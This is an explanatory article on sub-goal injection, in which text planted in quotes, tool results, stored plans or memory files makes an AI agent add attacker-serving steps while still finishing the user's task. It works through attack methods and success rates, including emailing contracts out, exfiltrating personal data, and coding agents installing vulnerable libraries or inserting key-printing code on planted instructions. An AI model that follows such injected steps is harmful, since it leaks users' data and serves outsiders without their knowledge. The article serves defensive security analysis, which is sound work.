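# Sub-goal injection in agent task plans

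## How an agent turns a request into steps, and where outside text gets in

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools such as email, files, a calendar or a web browser to act over several steps. The user states a request, called the parent task, and the agent divides it into smaller subtasks. Much of the information it needs is in documents and messages that strangers wrote. In sub-goal injection, an attacker plants text in this material where the agent will read it, and the agent adds the attacker's subtask to its plan while continuing the user's task.

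Consider an office assistant with access to a user's email, files and calendar. The user asks it to read a supplier's quote, compare it with the budget and schedule a review meeting. A sensible plan has four steps:

1. Open the supplier's quote and read the price and terms.
2. Look up the budget for the purchase.
3. Compare the two and write a short note on the difference.
4. Put a review meeting in the calendar and attach the note.

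According to another passage in the quote, existing contracts must first go to an outside address for verification. The user never asked for that, and none of the four steps sends a document out of the company. An agent that acts on the passage adds a fifth step. The other four still run, so the user gets the expected comparison and meeting. How the fifth step enters the plan depends on where the agent keeps the plan and when it reads the quote.

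### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, and the software around it turns some of that text into action. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual arrangement as a short algorithm. The software sends the model the conversation so far and a description of each available tool. The model replies with either prose or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with particular arguments. If the reply is a tool call, the software runs the function, appends the result to the conversation and sends the updated conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model replies with prose for the user.

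On the first pass through the loop, the office assistant makes a call to open the quote, which returns the quote's full text. On the second pass, the model receives the user's request, its earlier call and everything the supplier wrote, and uses all of it to produce the next call, presumably to open the budget. When it books the meeting, every document it has opened is still in the conversation, unless the software has trimmed it.

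The model never runs a tool itself. It outputs a request, and the application checks whether to run it. Costa and colleagues stress this separation because it lets ordinary software block the request.

### Where the plan lives

In many agents, the plan exists only as remarks in the running transcript. This design goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which lets a model write "thoughts" between its actions. An agent normally picks an action from a set A, based on all its earlier observations and actions. ReAct enlarges A to include any string of language. A thought has no effect on the outside world and brings back no observation, but it joins the context and so influences whatever the model produces next. Yao and colleagues used thoughts to break a goal into parts, track progress and change course when a search found nothing. The model they used, Google's PaLM-540B, is long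 out of date, but agents still interleave reasoning and tool calls. This matters for security because the plan and the tool results share one transcript, so a change of plan can be a single sentence that the model writes just after reading a web page.

Other agents write a plan first and hand it to a second model to carry out. *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a planner model to turn the request into an ordered list of subtasks and an executor model to carry out each subtask by making tool calls. Asked to follow the top contributor to a project on the code-hosting site GitHub, the planner writes two steps, first to open the contributors section and then to identify and follow the person at the top. The executor turns the first step into a click on a particular link. The rationale for the split is that a single model handling both strategy and detail tends to lose track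 on long tasks. On WebArena-Lite, a set of web-browsing tasks, the split alone raised an off-the-shelf model's success rate from 9.85% to 14.21%, and reaching 57.58% required special training.

A written plan may not constrain the executor much. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) distinguishes two arrangements that look alike from outside. In the first, the software passes the model's plan to the same step-by-step executor that an agent without a plan would use, so the plan is just more text in the context. In the second, the software passes the plan to an executor built for that type of plan, which enforces its structure. The first kind of executor can depart from the plan as soon as a tool result gives it a reason to.

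Other agents keep a queue of tasks and extend it as they work. An early, much-copied example is BabyAGI, a Python script that Yohei Nakajima shared in 2023. According to the *babyagi* documentation, the script takes the first task from a list, has a model carry it out and stores the result. It then calls the model again to write new tasks, giving it the overall objective, the finished task's description and result, and the current list. Another call sorts the list by priority, and the loop repeats. *What is BabyAGI?*, an IBM explainer by Belcic and Stryker, describes the same cycle. The result of each task is therefore, by design, an input to the function that writes the next ones. In the original script those results came from a language model, which limited the exposure to outside text. An agent that works the same way but reads the user's email passes strangers' words directly to the function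 that creates tasks.

A modern counterpart is the to-do list in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent adds an item when it identifies a task, marks it as in progress and then as completed, and deletes items it no longer needs. The current version supplies the list tools by default only on Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models, because newer ones keep track of multi-step work without a written list. So at least one widely used agent has moved back towards the implicit plan. This probably makes little difference to how well the agent works, but it leaves fewer written lists in which a person or a monitoring program could notice an item that nobody asked for.

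### Why agents plan again

An agent can write its plan once and never revise it. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) compares web agents that work this way with an agent that writes a new plan at every step. In the plan-once agents, the planner receives the goal and a screenshot of the starting page and writes one plan, and the executor then has up to 30 actions to finish the job.

Erdogan and colleagues give practical reasons for replanning. A planner cannot specify what to do with search results it has not seen, and if a search returns nothing, an executor with a fixed list may continue through steps that no longer make sense. Their planner therefore runs again after every action, using the current state of the page and the earlier plans and actions. Replanning also serves as a kind of memory, since whatever the agent has found out, such as the contributor's name, goes into the next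 version of the plan.

Costa and colleagues define the distinction more precisely. They call a task *data independent* if a single sequence of tool calls, with a single final answer, solves it whatever the files, inboxes and databases contain. Any other task is *data dependent*, and the planner has to observe tool results to complete it. For example, if a user asks the agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app, nobody can tell which tools the job needs until the list has been read. The supplier's quote is a milder case. The same four steps would work for almost any quote, but the note in step 3 depends on the price. If the quote has expired or refers to a second document, a helpful assistant ought to change the steps too.

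Re-planning is useful because it lets the agent change its actions based on what it reads. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), a proposal for securing agents that keep information from one request to the next, identifies this as the weak point of designs that alternate planning with tool use. Every time the planner runs after a tool result, untrusted text can affect the decisions that follow. Some defences fix the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted, but this prevents the agent from doing some tasks.

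### Instructions and data in one stream

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in content that an agent will read, so that the agent follows them. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work on prompt injection had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. They pointed out that a model which retrieves web pages or reads email also takes in text from people who have no access to the model. They found that text on a web page, even text invisible to a human visitor, could steer the Bing chatbot in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser. They also listed other routes, including emails, code repositories and snippets that a user copies from an attacker's site. They attributed the problem to a blurred line between data and instructions, which remains even though the products they tested are now outdated.

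The cause is that the model reads the whole conversation as one string. The software labels each message with a role (system, user, assistant or tool), but Costa and colleagues describe how it then joins all the messages together. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent that attack with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the input as a command. David C sees no equivalent for a language model, where "there is only ever 'next token'", and thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the problem. Telephone engineers once had the same problem with callers who whistled control tones down the line. Schneier on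 Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts that this ended only when a new signalling standard in the 1980s moved the commands to a separate channel.

Role labels help, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) groups them with delimiters and written warnings as good practice that doesn't create a hard boundary. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) offer an explanation in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They used probes of a model's internal activity to estimate which role it assigns to a piece of text, and found that injected text registered as the role whose style it imitated, whatever its label. They also planted forged reasoning, written to resemble the model's own, in user prompts and tool outputs. This attack worked 60% of the time against frontier models on which attacks otherwise almost never worked. The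 degree of role confusion the probes measured before the model produced any text also predicted whether an attack would succeed.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) formalize this point in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. They ask how well anyone could tell, from one internal vector, whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If both are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of vectors. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap, so perfect sorting requires no overlap. The vectors that enter the model are certain to overlap, because a word like "write" has the same vector in a user's request and in a supplier's quote. For the deeper layers, which combine each word with its context, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap,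 although this is the step that most needs proof. Their theorem also doesn't apply to systems in which separate software decides which tool calls may run.

The single stream is also a design choice. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) reports on two small open models, each trained once in the usual way and once to read its inputs as separate streams. The separated versions followed injected instructions less often on nearly every benchmark, without any training against attacks. This reduced the risk in small research models but falls well short of guaranteeing protection.

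Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, object to describing prompt injections as instructions hidden in data. Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The email contains no hidden command. The agent needs to know whether the approval is real, and a defence that blocks all such statements will also block the true ones. The passage in the supplier's quote can likewise state a requirement that real suppliers sometimes have, without giving any order, and leave the agent to infer what to do.

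### The points of entry

The quote is the obvious way in for the attacker's passage, but the same claim could reach the plan from several directions.

| Point of entry | Untrusted text in the example | When it can alter the four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Planner input | The quote itself, if the user attaches it to the request | Before step 1 |
| Tool descriptions | Usage notes for a calendar tool from an outside developer | Before step 1, and at each later choice of tool |
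| Tool results | The text of the quote; a comment in the budget file | After the step that fetches it |
| Stored plan or notes | A to-do item or saved summary based on the quote | Whenever the agent reads it back |
| Messages from other agents | A summary of the quote by a helper agent | Whenever the message arrives |

In the original version of the example, the supplier's claim enters through a tool result. Step 1 brings the passage into the conversation, and an agent that replans at that point writes the remaining steps with the claim in its context. The word "first" in the claim places the new subtask before the comparison. An agent with a task queue would add the subtask to its list, while a ReAct agent might send the email through a tool call without ever writing the subtask into a plan.

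An agent that writes its plan at the start can still take in outside text while planning. The web agents in *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* plan from a screenshot of the starting page, so the planner's input includes content from whoever wrote that page. The office assistant's planner also receives outside text if the user attaches the quote to the request.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust tool descriptions. Girrens and Wang warn that tool names, descriptions and input formats normally go into the planner's context, so a malicious developer can bias the plan before any tool has run. Costa and colleagues assume the descriptions are trustworthy. This assumption is reasonable for a company that writes its own tools but much less so for a user who installs them from a public directory, and any guarantee that depends on it holds only for the company.

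When an agent stores outside text, an instruction in that text can take effect later. Girrens and Wang describe an agent that retrieves an invoice on Monday and keeps the details, and a user who says on Tuesday to pay the invoice they discussed the day before. If the invoice contained an instruction, that instruction can reach the planner on Tuesday as part of the agent's own records. They also warn, about plans in general, that an agent can carry out the right steps and still pay the wrong person if the attacker has changed only the account number.

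Messages from other agents are harder to classify, because the origin of a request is often unclear by the time the agent acts on it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian list the user, a third party, another agent and a skill file (a set of saved instructions) from an untrusted repository as possible senders. Suppose the office assistant asks a helper agent to read the quote, and the helper reports the price, the delivery date and the need to have existing contracts verified first. The planner then receives the supplier's claim as one line in the helper's summary, and the wording doesn't show who first made it.

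## Adding a subtask compared with replacing the goal

Sub-goal injection and goal replacement differ in whether the agent still does what the user asked. Let g be the parent task and (s₁, …, sₙ) the plan the agent would have followed without reading the attacker's text. After sub-goal injection, the agent follows a plan that still achieves g but includes a step a that serves the attacker, for example (s₁, a, s₂, …, sₙ). After goal replacement, it follows a plan for some other goal. If the agent never writes its plan down, the same definitions apply to the sequence of tool calls it makes.

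In the supplier example, g is the budget comparison and the review meeting, n is 4, and a is the email that sends existing contracts to an outside address.

The definition works only if g is fairly narrow. A user who asks for a price comparison presumably also wants the company's contracts to stay private. If g included every such wish, any harmful extra step would prevent g from being achieved, and no harmful attack would count as sub-goal injection. So g covers only the result that the user requested and would look for afterwards.

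The added step also has to be unnecessary for g, since agents often have good reasons to add steps. If the quote refers to a separate price list, the assistant should open that too, even though a stranger's document prompted it to. A simple test is whether the rest of the plan would still achieve g without the step. The comparison and the meeting don't depend on emailing contracts to anyone, so the email is an addition. But the test sometimes requires facts that the agent doesn't have. If the supplier really won't honour quotes without a verification, an unverified quote would make the comparison worth little, and the agent has only the supplier's word for this. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's refund email, with its unconfirmed approval, raises the same difficulty.

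Agents also fail at tasks when nobody is attacking them. If the assistant emails the contracts but never books the meeting, it may have dropped the user's task, or it may have kept the task in its plan and made an ordinary mistake. To tell these apart, a tester has to read the plan and the tool calls, or run the same task without the injected text to see how often the agent fails.

### The attacker's three aims

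*Context manipulation attacks* (Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues, 2025) lists three things an attacker might want from an agent working on someone else's task. The attacker might want the agent to perform an unauthorised task in addition to the user's, to perform one instead of the user's, or to perform the user's task with reasoning or data the attacker has corrupted. The paper studies web agents whose stored context an attacker can edit, but an attacker who writes a web page or a supplier's quote can have the same aims.

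In one example of an added subtask, a user asks for a paneer butter masala recipe. Under the altered plan, the agent is also supposed to search for nearby restaurants that serve the dish, then enter the user's name, address and date of birth on the attacker's website. The agent enters these details and then gives the user the recipe.

The three aims look like this in the case of the supplier's quote:

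| Attacker's aim | What happens to the four steps | What the user receives | What would reveal the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a task | All four run, and the agent also emails existing contracts to an outside address | The note and the meeting | The email in the sent folder, or the extra tool call in a log |
| Replace the task | Only step 1 runs; the agent then finds and emails the contracts | No note and no meeting | The missing meeting, as well as the email |
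| Corrupt the task | All four run, but step 3 leaves out a delivery charge because the quote says to ignore it | The meeting, and a note that understates the price | A comparison of the note with the full terms of the quote |

Users are most likely to notice replacement, because they don't get what they asked for. An attacker who lets the user's task finish loses nothing and gains time before anyone investigates. Corruption leaves even less evidence, because the assistant opens the same files and books the same meeting as it would without the injection. A program that compares the assistant's tool calls with the user's request could catch the email of contracts but would probably miss the misleading note.

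Some attacks fit more than one aim. Patlan and colleagues name four types of attack: false reasoning, advertisement injection, privacy leakage and goal hijacking. In an advertisement injection, the agent might finish a search and then recommend an unrelated app, which adds to the answer without requiring an extra tool call. If the user had asked which app to buy, the same recommendation would corrupt the answer. Goal hijacking corresponds to replacing the goal, but the plan-injection benchmark that Patlan and colleagues built has no separate category for it. The benchmark covers wrong facts, slanted opinions, advertisements and leaked personal data.

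### A sixth problem in a quiz

Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, reports an experiment that is about as small as a demonstration of an added subtask can be. He used two versions of an Algebra II quiz that looked identical on the page. Each had five problems, an ungraded example and an optional challenge. A PDF can hold machine-readable text that differs from what it displays, and in the second version this text included a sixth problem, which asked for the solutions of t² − 11t + 24 = 0. It also contained several other additions:

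- an extra part of problem 3 that told an AI solver to identify its provider and version
- a request involving a cryptographic signature
- an instruction borrowed from *The Shining*
- two of the visible questions in reverse order.

Howard gave each version to two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, in a fresh session and asked for a complete worked answer sheet. With the ordinary quiz, both solved the five problems and the challenge. With the altered one, both also solved the sixth problem correctly, with the answers 3 and 8. Neither complied with the signing request, reproduced the phrase from *The Shining* or visibly answered the question about its identity, and both kept to the printed order. Claude explained on its answer sheet that problem 6 was in the text layer but not on the printed page, and that it had included the problem for completeness. Codex noted on its sheet that problem 6 wasn't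 part of the visible quiz and that it treated embedded notes to an AI as document content rather than instructions, but it solved the problem anyway.

Howard ran each assistant once on each version. Four answer sheets are too few to estimate a failure rate, and he doesn't claim one. He also couldn't control how the assistants extracted text from the PDF. But both assistants solved the equation he had planted, so there isn't much doubt that the extra work came from it.

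The sixth problem was the same kind of work that the user had requested, whereas the requests that the assistants ignored concerned the assistants themselves. This fits the idea that an agent is more likely to accept an extra subtask that resembles the parent task. However, the hidden items also differed in other ways, and asking for a "complete" answer sheet may have encouraged the assistants to include everything they found.

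It's debatable whether a harmless extra item like this counts as an attack. Howard grants that the equation wasn't dangerous in itself, but objects that it enlarged the assignment beyond what the printed page showed. But nobody lost anything, and both answer sheets disclosed the extra problem. The user had asked for answers to the attached quiz, which could reasonably mean everything in the file. Invisible text left over from an earlier draft could have had the same effect without an attacker.

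Whether an added step meets the definition depends on whom it serves and whether the user's request covers it, regardless of how much damage it does. Suppose a teacher plants the sixth problem in invisible text to catch students who give their homework to an AI. A student who hands in an answer to it reveals that they used one. The algebra is harmless, but the step serves the teacher at the student's expense. An advertisement after a search also serves someone else, though it may inconvenience the user very little.

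By this standard, Howard's experiment demonstrates the mechanism but isn't much of an attack. A larger test using only harmless items would measure how readily an agent takes on extra work. That might be a poor guide to how readily it would email contracts to a stranger, since the same two assistants ignored the signing request in the same file.

### Borderline cases

An attacker can leave every step in place and change a value inside one of them, such as the account number in Girrens and Wang's warning. Suppose the quote names an extra contact for all correspondence, and the assistant adds that address to the meeting invitation in step 4. The invitation has the note attached, so an outsider learns the company's budget. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a catalogue of threats from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project, describes a similar attack that tricks a booking system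 into reserving 500 seats instead of one.

These are corrupted tasks, since there is no separate step to delete. But this depends on how finely the plan is divided. If "invite the supplier's contact" counts as its own subtask, then an added subtask leaked the budget. Tool calls are a better unit than written steps because each call must have an exact form, while a model can describe its plan loosely. Even with this unit, the invitation is a single call with one extra address. A defence that checks which tools the agent uses, but not their arguments, would miss that address.

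Reordering the steps also adds nothing to the plan, and it is often harmless. The assistant could look up the budget before it opens the quote and still write the same note. Order matters when one step is a check on another. If the user had asked the assistant to accept the quote only if it fits the budget, a plan to accept first and compare afterwards would include every step but no longer achieve g, because the condition was part of the request. This is also corruption, even though the user wanted each step.

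Gradual drift is harder to classify because it can begin as addition and end as replacement. In what OWASP calls gradual plan injection, an attacker introduces subtle sub-goals over time, and the agent moves away from its original objectives while its reasoning still looks logical. For example, the supplier's verification service might reply with a request for a list of other suppliers, and then with a form to complete for each one. The price comparison is still in the plan, but the agent is now doing most of its work for the supplier.

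Many agents, including the plan-once web agents in *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, can also take only a limited number of actions. Enough added subtasks would use up the actions needed for the user's remaining steps, even if no injected text told the agent to abandon the task. The attack becomes replacement once deleting the attacker's steps no longer leaves a plan that achieves g. A monitor that compares each new plan only with the previous one could easily miss this shift, because every change is small. Comparing each plan with the original request would be more likely to detect it.

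### How OWASP classifies these attacks

OWASP puts gradual plan injection in a category called Intent Breaking and Goal Manipulation. It considers agents that reason as they go, such as those based on ReAct, particularly exposed to these attacks. The category also includes direct plan injection, a form of goal replacement in which an attacker tells a chatbot to ignore its original instructions and use its tools for something else. In indirect plan injection, a tool returns hidden instructions that the agent mistakes for part of its own goal. This counts as adding a subtask if the agent also finishes the user's task, and as replacing the goal if it doesn't.

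The same catalogue has other examples that could be added subtasks. Under Tool Misuse, an attacker gets a customer service agent to extract valuable customer records and email them out. Under Identity Spoofing and Impersonation, planted instructions lead an agent to send malicious emails on a user's behalf. Emailing the contracts in the supplier example has something in common with all three categories. The catalogue acknowledges part of this overlap by mentioning agent hijacking under both tool misuse and goal manipulation.

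OWASP (2025) also published the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. Its first entry, ASI01, is Agent Goal Hijack. In the slide deck *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026), one of the list's leaders, describes this as an agent being "steered toward someone else's objectives" and warns that a small planted instruction can "flip the entire plan". Both phrases suggest replacement. His example is a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot that leaked data without the victim clicking on anything. A user asks for a summary of an email thread that contains a hidden request for the full conversation and earlier attachments. According to the slides, the agent shifts from summarising the thread to sending the material outside the company. Sotiropoulos doesn't mention whether the user still gets a summary, which would distinguish addition from replacement.

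In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the post that announced the list, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) also give EchoLeak as an example of goal hijacking, writing that hidden prompts turned copilots into "silent exfiltration engines". Such an attack would stay silent much more easily if the user received the summary as usual. So the entry seems broad enough to include added subtasks, even though its name suggests that the user's goal has been replaced. One of Sotiropoulos's slides calls it "Agent Behavior Hijack", which describes an added step better.

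The boundary with the next entry, Tool Misuse and Exploitation, is also unclear. Sotiropoulos's example for that entry is an agent with a tool for clearing old items. An attacker's input leads the agent to treat valid records as old and start deleting them, and the agent then emails the affected data to an outsider. The deletion is a legitimate step with a corrupted value, and the email is probably an added step.

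A single category for addition and replacement makes sense for prevention because both attacks can enter through the same text and use the same tools. For example, a company that restricts where its assistant can send email limits the damage from either. Broad categories are probably also easier to match across different lists. The 2026 edition of OWASP's separate top ten for language-model applications expands its mappings to other frameworks, including the agentic list (OWASP, 2026).

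The combined category is less helpful for detecting attacks. Among its measures against goal manipulation, OWASP recommends a second model that checks the agent and flags "significant goal deviations". In the supplier example, the assistant reads the quote, sends an email, looks up the budget, writes the note and books the meeting. It still pursues the user's goal, so a check for changed goals might not flag anything. Under tool misuse, OWASP recommends validating tool calls before they run, which would at least check the email. A security team that chose its defences from the goal manipulation entry alone could overlook this measure. OWASP could fix the problem without a new category by asking people who report incidents or publish test results to record whether the agent also finished the user's task.

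## Changing the plan before the agent starts work

An attacker who wants the office assistant to email contracts can try to get that step into the plan before any work begins. The attacker can edit the plan where the software stores it, so that the assistant opens a to-do list with five items and treats all five as its own. This requires access that a stranger rarely has. Without that access, the attacker can still put text where the planner will read it while writing the list, such as in a quote that the user attaches to the request, but the planner may leave the step out.

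### Plan injection

Patlan and colleagues call the first route plan injection. They describe what an agent's model receives at any moment as a context with four parts:

c = (p, d, k, h)

Here p is the user's prompts, d is outside data such as web pages, k is fixed knowledge, including the system prompt, and h is the stored history. The model assigns a probability to each possible action, the agent takes the most probable one, and the result updates the context. An attacker inserts a text δ of limited size into one of these parts. Direct prompt injection inserts it into p, indirect prompt injection into d, and memory injection into h. An agent with a planner has a fifth part, the plan P, and plan injection inserts δ there.

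An attacker needs to do little to disguise a step inserted into P, because P is where the planner's earlier output belongs. The forged reasoning that Ye and colleagues planted in tool outputs needed more disguise.

The experiments used two open-source web agents. Agent-E has a planner, which can revise the plan after every step, and a separate executor, which operates the browser. Browser-use has no planner. A single controller picks the next action based on the user's goal and the stored record of past actions, so the attacker's text went into that record. Both agents ran on GPT-4o, with the smaller GPT-4o-mini operating the browser.

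Patlan and colleagues wrote injections at three levels of sophistication. The table applies each level to the supplier's quote and gives the share of runs in which Agent-E sent private data to the attacker.

| Level | Relation to the user's task | In the supplier example | Private data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated step | None | "Email the contracts to this address" appears among the steps | 0% |
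| Task-aligned step | Same subject | The step describes the contracts as relevant to the quote | 35.6% |
| Context-chained step | A bridging step connects it to the task | The agent first checks whether the supplier has an existing contract, then finds it, then sends it for verification | 53.3% |

These rates come from their plan-injection benchmark, which has 15 tasks in each of four categories (facts, opinions, advertisements and private data), with each task run five times. Only the private-data tasks were tested with context-chained steps. Opinions were the easiest to change. An unrelated instruction changed the answer in 70.7% of runs and a task-aligned one in 94.7%, even when the opinion was absurd. For facts, the rates were 0% and 18.7%. Task-aligned advertisements worked in 78.7% of runs. Patlan and colleagues attribute the gap between facts and opinions to the constraints of the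 task. An agent that looks up the country with the largest population will find pages that contradict the injected answer, but there is no definitive answer to which gadget has been the most influential.

The 35.6% figure looks slightly off, because fifteen tasks with five runs each make 75 runs, and no whole number of successes out of 75 rounds to 35.6%. Sixteen out of 45 does, so this figure may be based on fewer runs than the others. The "17.7% increase" that Patlan and colleagues report for context-chained steps is the difference between 53.3% and 35.6% in percentage points. In relative terms, the bridging step raised the success rate by half.

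To explain the ranking, they measured how close each injection was in meaning to the user's task and to the attacker's goal. Context-chained injections balanced the two best. This analysis covers about nine tasks, the first fifth of a second set. Context-chained injections also tend to contain more steps than the others, which may be another reason they worked better.

### Plan injection with prompt defences in place

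The second benchmark compares plan injection with ordinary prompt injection. Its 45 tasks, five from each of nine areas, come from WebVoyager, a collection of tasks on real websites. The attacker always wanted the user's name, date of birth and address sent to an outside site. In one condition the attacker's text appeared in a single retrieved page, in another it appeared in every retrieved page, and in a third it went into the stored context once, at the start.

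Without defences, both kinds of attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on both agents. Patlan and colleagues then added safety guidelines to the system prompt and wrapped retrieved pages in tags, with a warning that the contents were data, not instructions. After that, prompt injection was far less successful, but context-chained injections into stored context still worked 46% of the time on Agent-E and 63% on Browser-use.

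This defence puts tags around retrieved pages, so it never touched the attacker's text, which was in the plan. The two attacks worked about equally well without defences, which suggests that the later difference comes mostly from where the defences apply. A company that labels web pages as untrusted should therefore not expect the label to protect its agent's notes.

Agent-E resisted injected steps better than Browser-use at every level with figures for both. Task-aligned steps worked 20.6% of the time on Agent-E and 31% on Browser-use, where even unrelated steps worked 19% of the time. Patlan and colleagues credit Agent-E's planner, which checks a step against the user's request before passing it on. That is plausible, but the agents differ in other ways, and the attacker's text went into one agent's plan and the other's history. The 17-point gap for context-chained steps amounts to about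 eight of the 45 tasks.

GPT-4o is also an old model. Patlan and colleagues say that initial experiments with stronger reasoning models suggested lower success rates, but they give no figures.

### How much access the attacker needs

Patlan and colleagues deliberately limit their attacker to inserting text into stored context. The attacker can't change the user's instruction, the web pages, the system prompt or the agent's code. Patlan and colleagues call this the weakest form of context manipulation and treat their results as a lower bound on how vulnerable the agents are.

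The restrictions are real, but they exclude publishing a web page or sending an email, which almost any attacker can do. The attacker instead gets write access to the agent's internal state. On Agent-E, the plan exists only for one session, so the attacker must also alter it after the planner writes it and before the planner consults it again.

The attacker in the second benchmark could also read the user's request, the data the agent had retrieved and the agent's history. Another language model saw all three before writing each injection. A context-chained step is persuasive because it follows from the particular task, and an attacker who doesn't know the task would have to guess it. The results are better read as estimates of what happens after someone has broken into the agent's storage.

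According to Patlan and colleagues, attackers could break in through poorly protected files on the user's device, cloud services that store an agent's context, or malicious browser extensions. They also point to the AI company DeepSeek, which left a database publicly accessible and exposed chat contexts and access keys. A malicious extension that can rewrite the plan can probably read the user's name and address without the agent's help, so plan injection is most useful to an attacker when the agent can do something the attacker can't, such as send email from the user's account.

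An attacker who can't write to an agent's stored state might get the agent to do it for them. Patlan and others showed this earlier with ElizaOS, a financial agent. Text injected through a prompt was saved in a conversation history shared between users, and later sessions sent cryptocurrency to the attacker's wallet. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) sets out the conditions for a similar attack by email, in which the attacker can neither access the stored state directly nor see how the agent responds. In that paper, an attack counts as successful only if the agent saves the false memory, the visible reply doesn't reveal it, and the memory later changes what the agent does.

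For an attacker of this kind, the overall chance of success is the chance that the agent stores the text multiplied by the chance that it later acts on the stored text. Patlan and colleagues measured only how often the agent acts on text already stored. If an email got a step into the plan one time in ten, their 46% success rate would fall to less than 5%.

Attackers may have a low chance of making current coding agents write malicious content into their own memory files. Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tried this with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in an initial exploration for *Bad Memory*. They didn't readily succeed, though the paper gives no success rate. The rest of their study, like the study by Patlan and colleagues, starts with the malicious text already in place.

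### Where deployed agents keep their plans

Whether anyone else can edit a plan depends mainly on which folder it is in.

| Stored text | Usual location | Who else could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code plans | A folder in the user's home directory; a setting can move them into the project | Malicious software running as the user; collaborators, if the plans are in a shared project |
| Cursor plans | A folder in the user's home directory | Malicious software running as the user |
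| The plan file of the *planning-with-files* add-on | The project folder | Collaborators, if the file is shared; the agent itself, when it copies text from the web |
| Standing instructions (CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md) | Often the project's repository | Anyone who can commit changes to the project |

The default for Claude Code comes from brewpirate's *File & Directory Handling*, an unofficial copy of the settings documentation. According to the same page, a project's own settings can choose the folder for plans but not the folder for the agent's automatic memory. The memory restriction is meant to stop a shared repository from redirecting memory to a sensitive location.

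Cursor, another coding tool, also keeps plans in the user's home folder, and some of its users dislike this. In the forum post *Plan files location*, a user complains that several people working on a project can't share access to the plans. Another post, *Have the ability to save plans to the project folder*, asks for a way to commit plans with the code. Both requests are sensible, since a plan explains why the code changed. But every contributor can edit a plan in a shared repository. Check Point Research raises this problem about Claude Code's project settings, which anyone with commit access can modify and which teammates inherit when they copy the project.

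The most exposed design is probably *planning-with-files*, an add-on that keeps a plan, a list of findings and a progress log as files on disk. Before every tool call, a small program (a hook) reads the plan file back into the agent's context so that the agent doesn't lose track of its goal. Its developer, Adi, explains in *My Claude Code Skill Got Flagged by a Security Scanner* that this also repeats any hostile text that gets into the file. If the agent copies a passage from a web search into its plan, the hook repeats it at each later step. A version of the hook quoted by the security company Mondoo reads only the first 30 lines, so it wouldn't repeat text further down.

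Adi removed the web tools from the add-on's list of allowed tools and told the agent to write web results only to the findings file, which the hook didn't read. The second measure is an instruction to the model, and it matters only if the agent still gets web content some other way. He then checked that the add-on still worked, and it met 29 of 30 requirements, such as creating the right files. None of the requirements he describes involves an attack. OpenClaw's *Planning with files*, a later listing of the add-on for another agent, still has hooks that insert parts of the plan into the context.

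Collaborators can't change files in a user's home folder, but malicious software can. In Cisco's demonstration on Claude Code, the user asked the agent to set up a repository and approved installing its software packages. A script in one of the packages then overwrote the agent's memory files for every project. Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of these files into its system prompt, and the altered agent recommended storing a password-like key directly in the source code, with no warning. Anthropic removed these memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. It also took the position that scripts running as the user are fully trusted and that users are responsible for the packages they install.

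Criminals have used similar access. The security company Tenable found that a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud, which spreads through public software packages, searches a developer's home folder for the configuration files of AI coding tools and adds a command to them that runs the malware whenever the developer starts a session. The command keeps the worm running and doesn't add a subtask, but software that can rewrite those files could also rewrite a plan in the same folder.

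### Planted instructions in current coding agents

Few studies have edited the plans of current agents, but some have planted instructions in nearby files. Gadgil and colleagues built a workspace for a fictional software engineer and asked each agent to add a pathfinding algorithm to a small project. In one test, a file of project preferences included an instruction to install an old version of a software library with known security flaws. The task was unrelated to that library, so the installation was an added subtask.

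Claude Haiku 4.5 ran the installation in all ten trials, Claude Opus 4.7 in nine and GPT-5.5 in eight. GPT-5.2 never ran it, but it didn't recognise an attack either. In the paper's example, GPT-5.2 moved the instruction into AGENTS.md, the most trusted file in the workspace, and left the user to install the library.

A second instruction told the agent to put code that reads and prints the user's private key into every new file. Haiku complied in eight of ten trials and GPT-5.2 in three, while Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 always refused. So the two stronger models rejected an obviously dangerous step but usually accepted one that looked like routine setup. This agrees with Patlan and colleagues' finding that an added step works better when it suits the task. But the two instructions were in different files, one of which the software loaded automatically, and Gadgil and colleagues warn against comparing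 their compliance rates directly.

They also ran sequences in which the agent met the same planted instruction twice, with an unrelated session in between. Haiku added the key-reading code in 60% of the first sessions and in all of the second ones. By then the code was already in one of the project's files, which apparently made it look normal. But the single-session test had found a rate of 80% for the same first step, and with ten trials per test, differences of this size could easily be chance. Opus refused every time but left the instruction in the file, where a later session with a weaker model could still find it.

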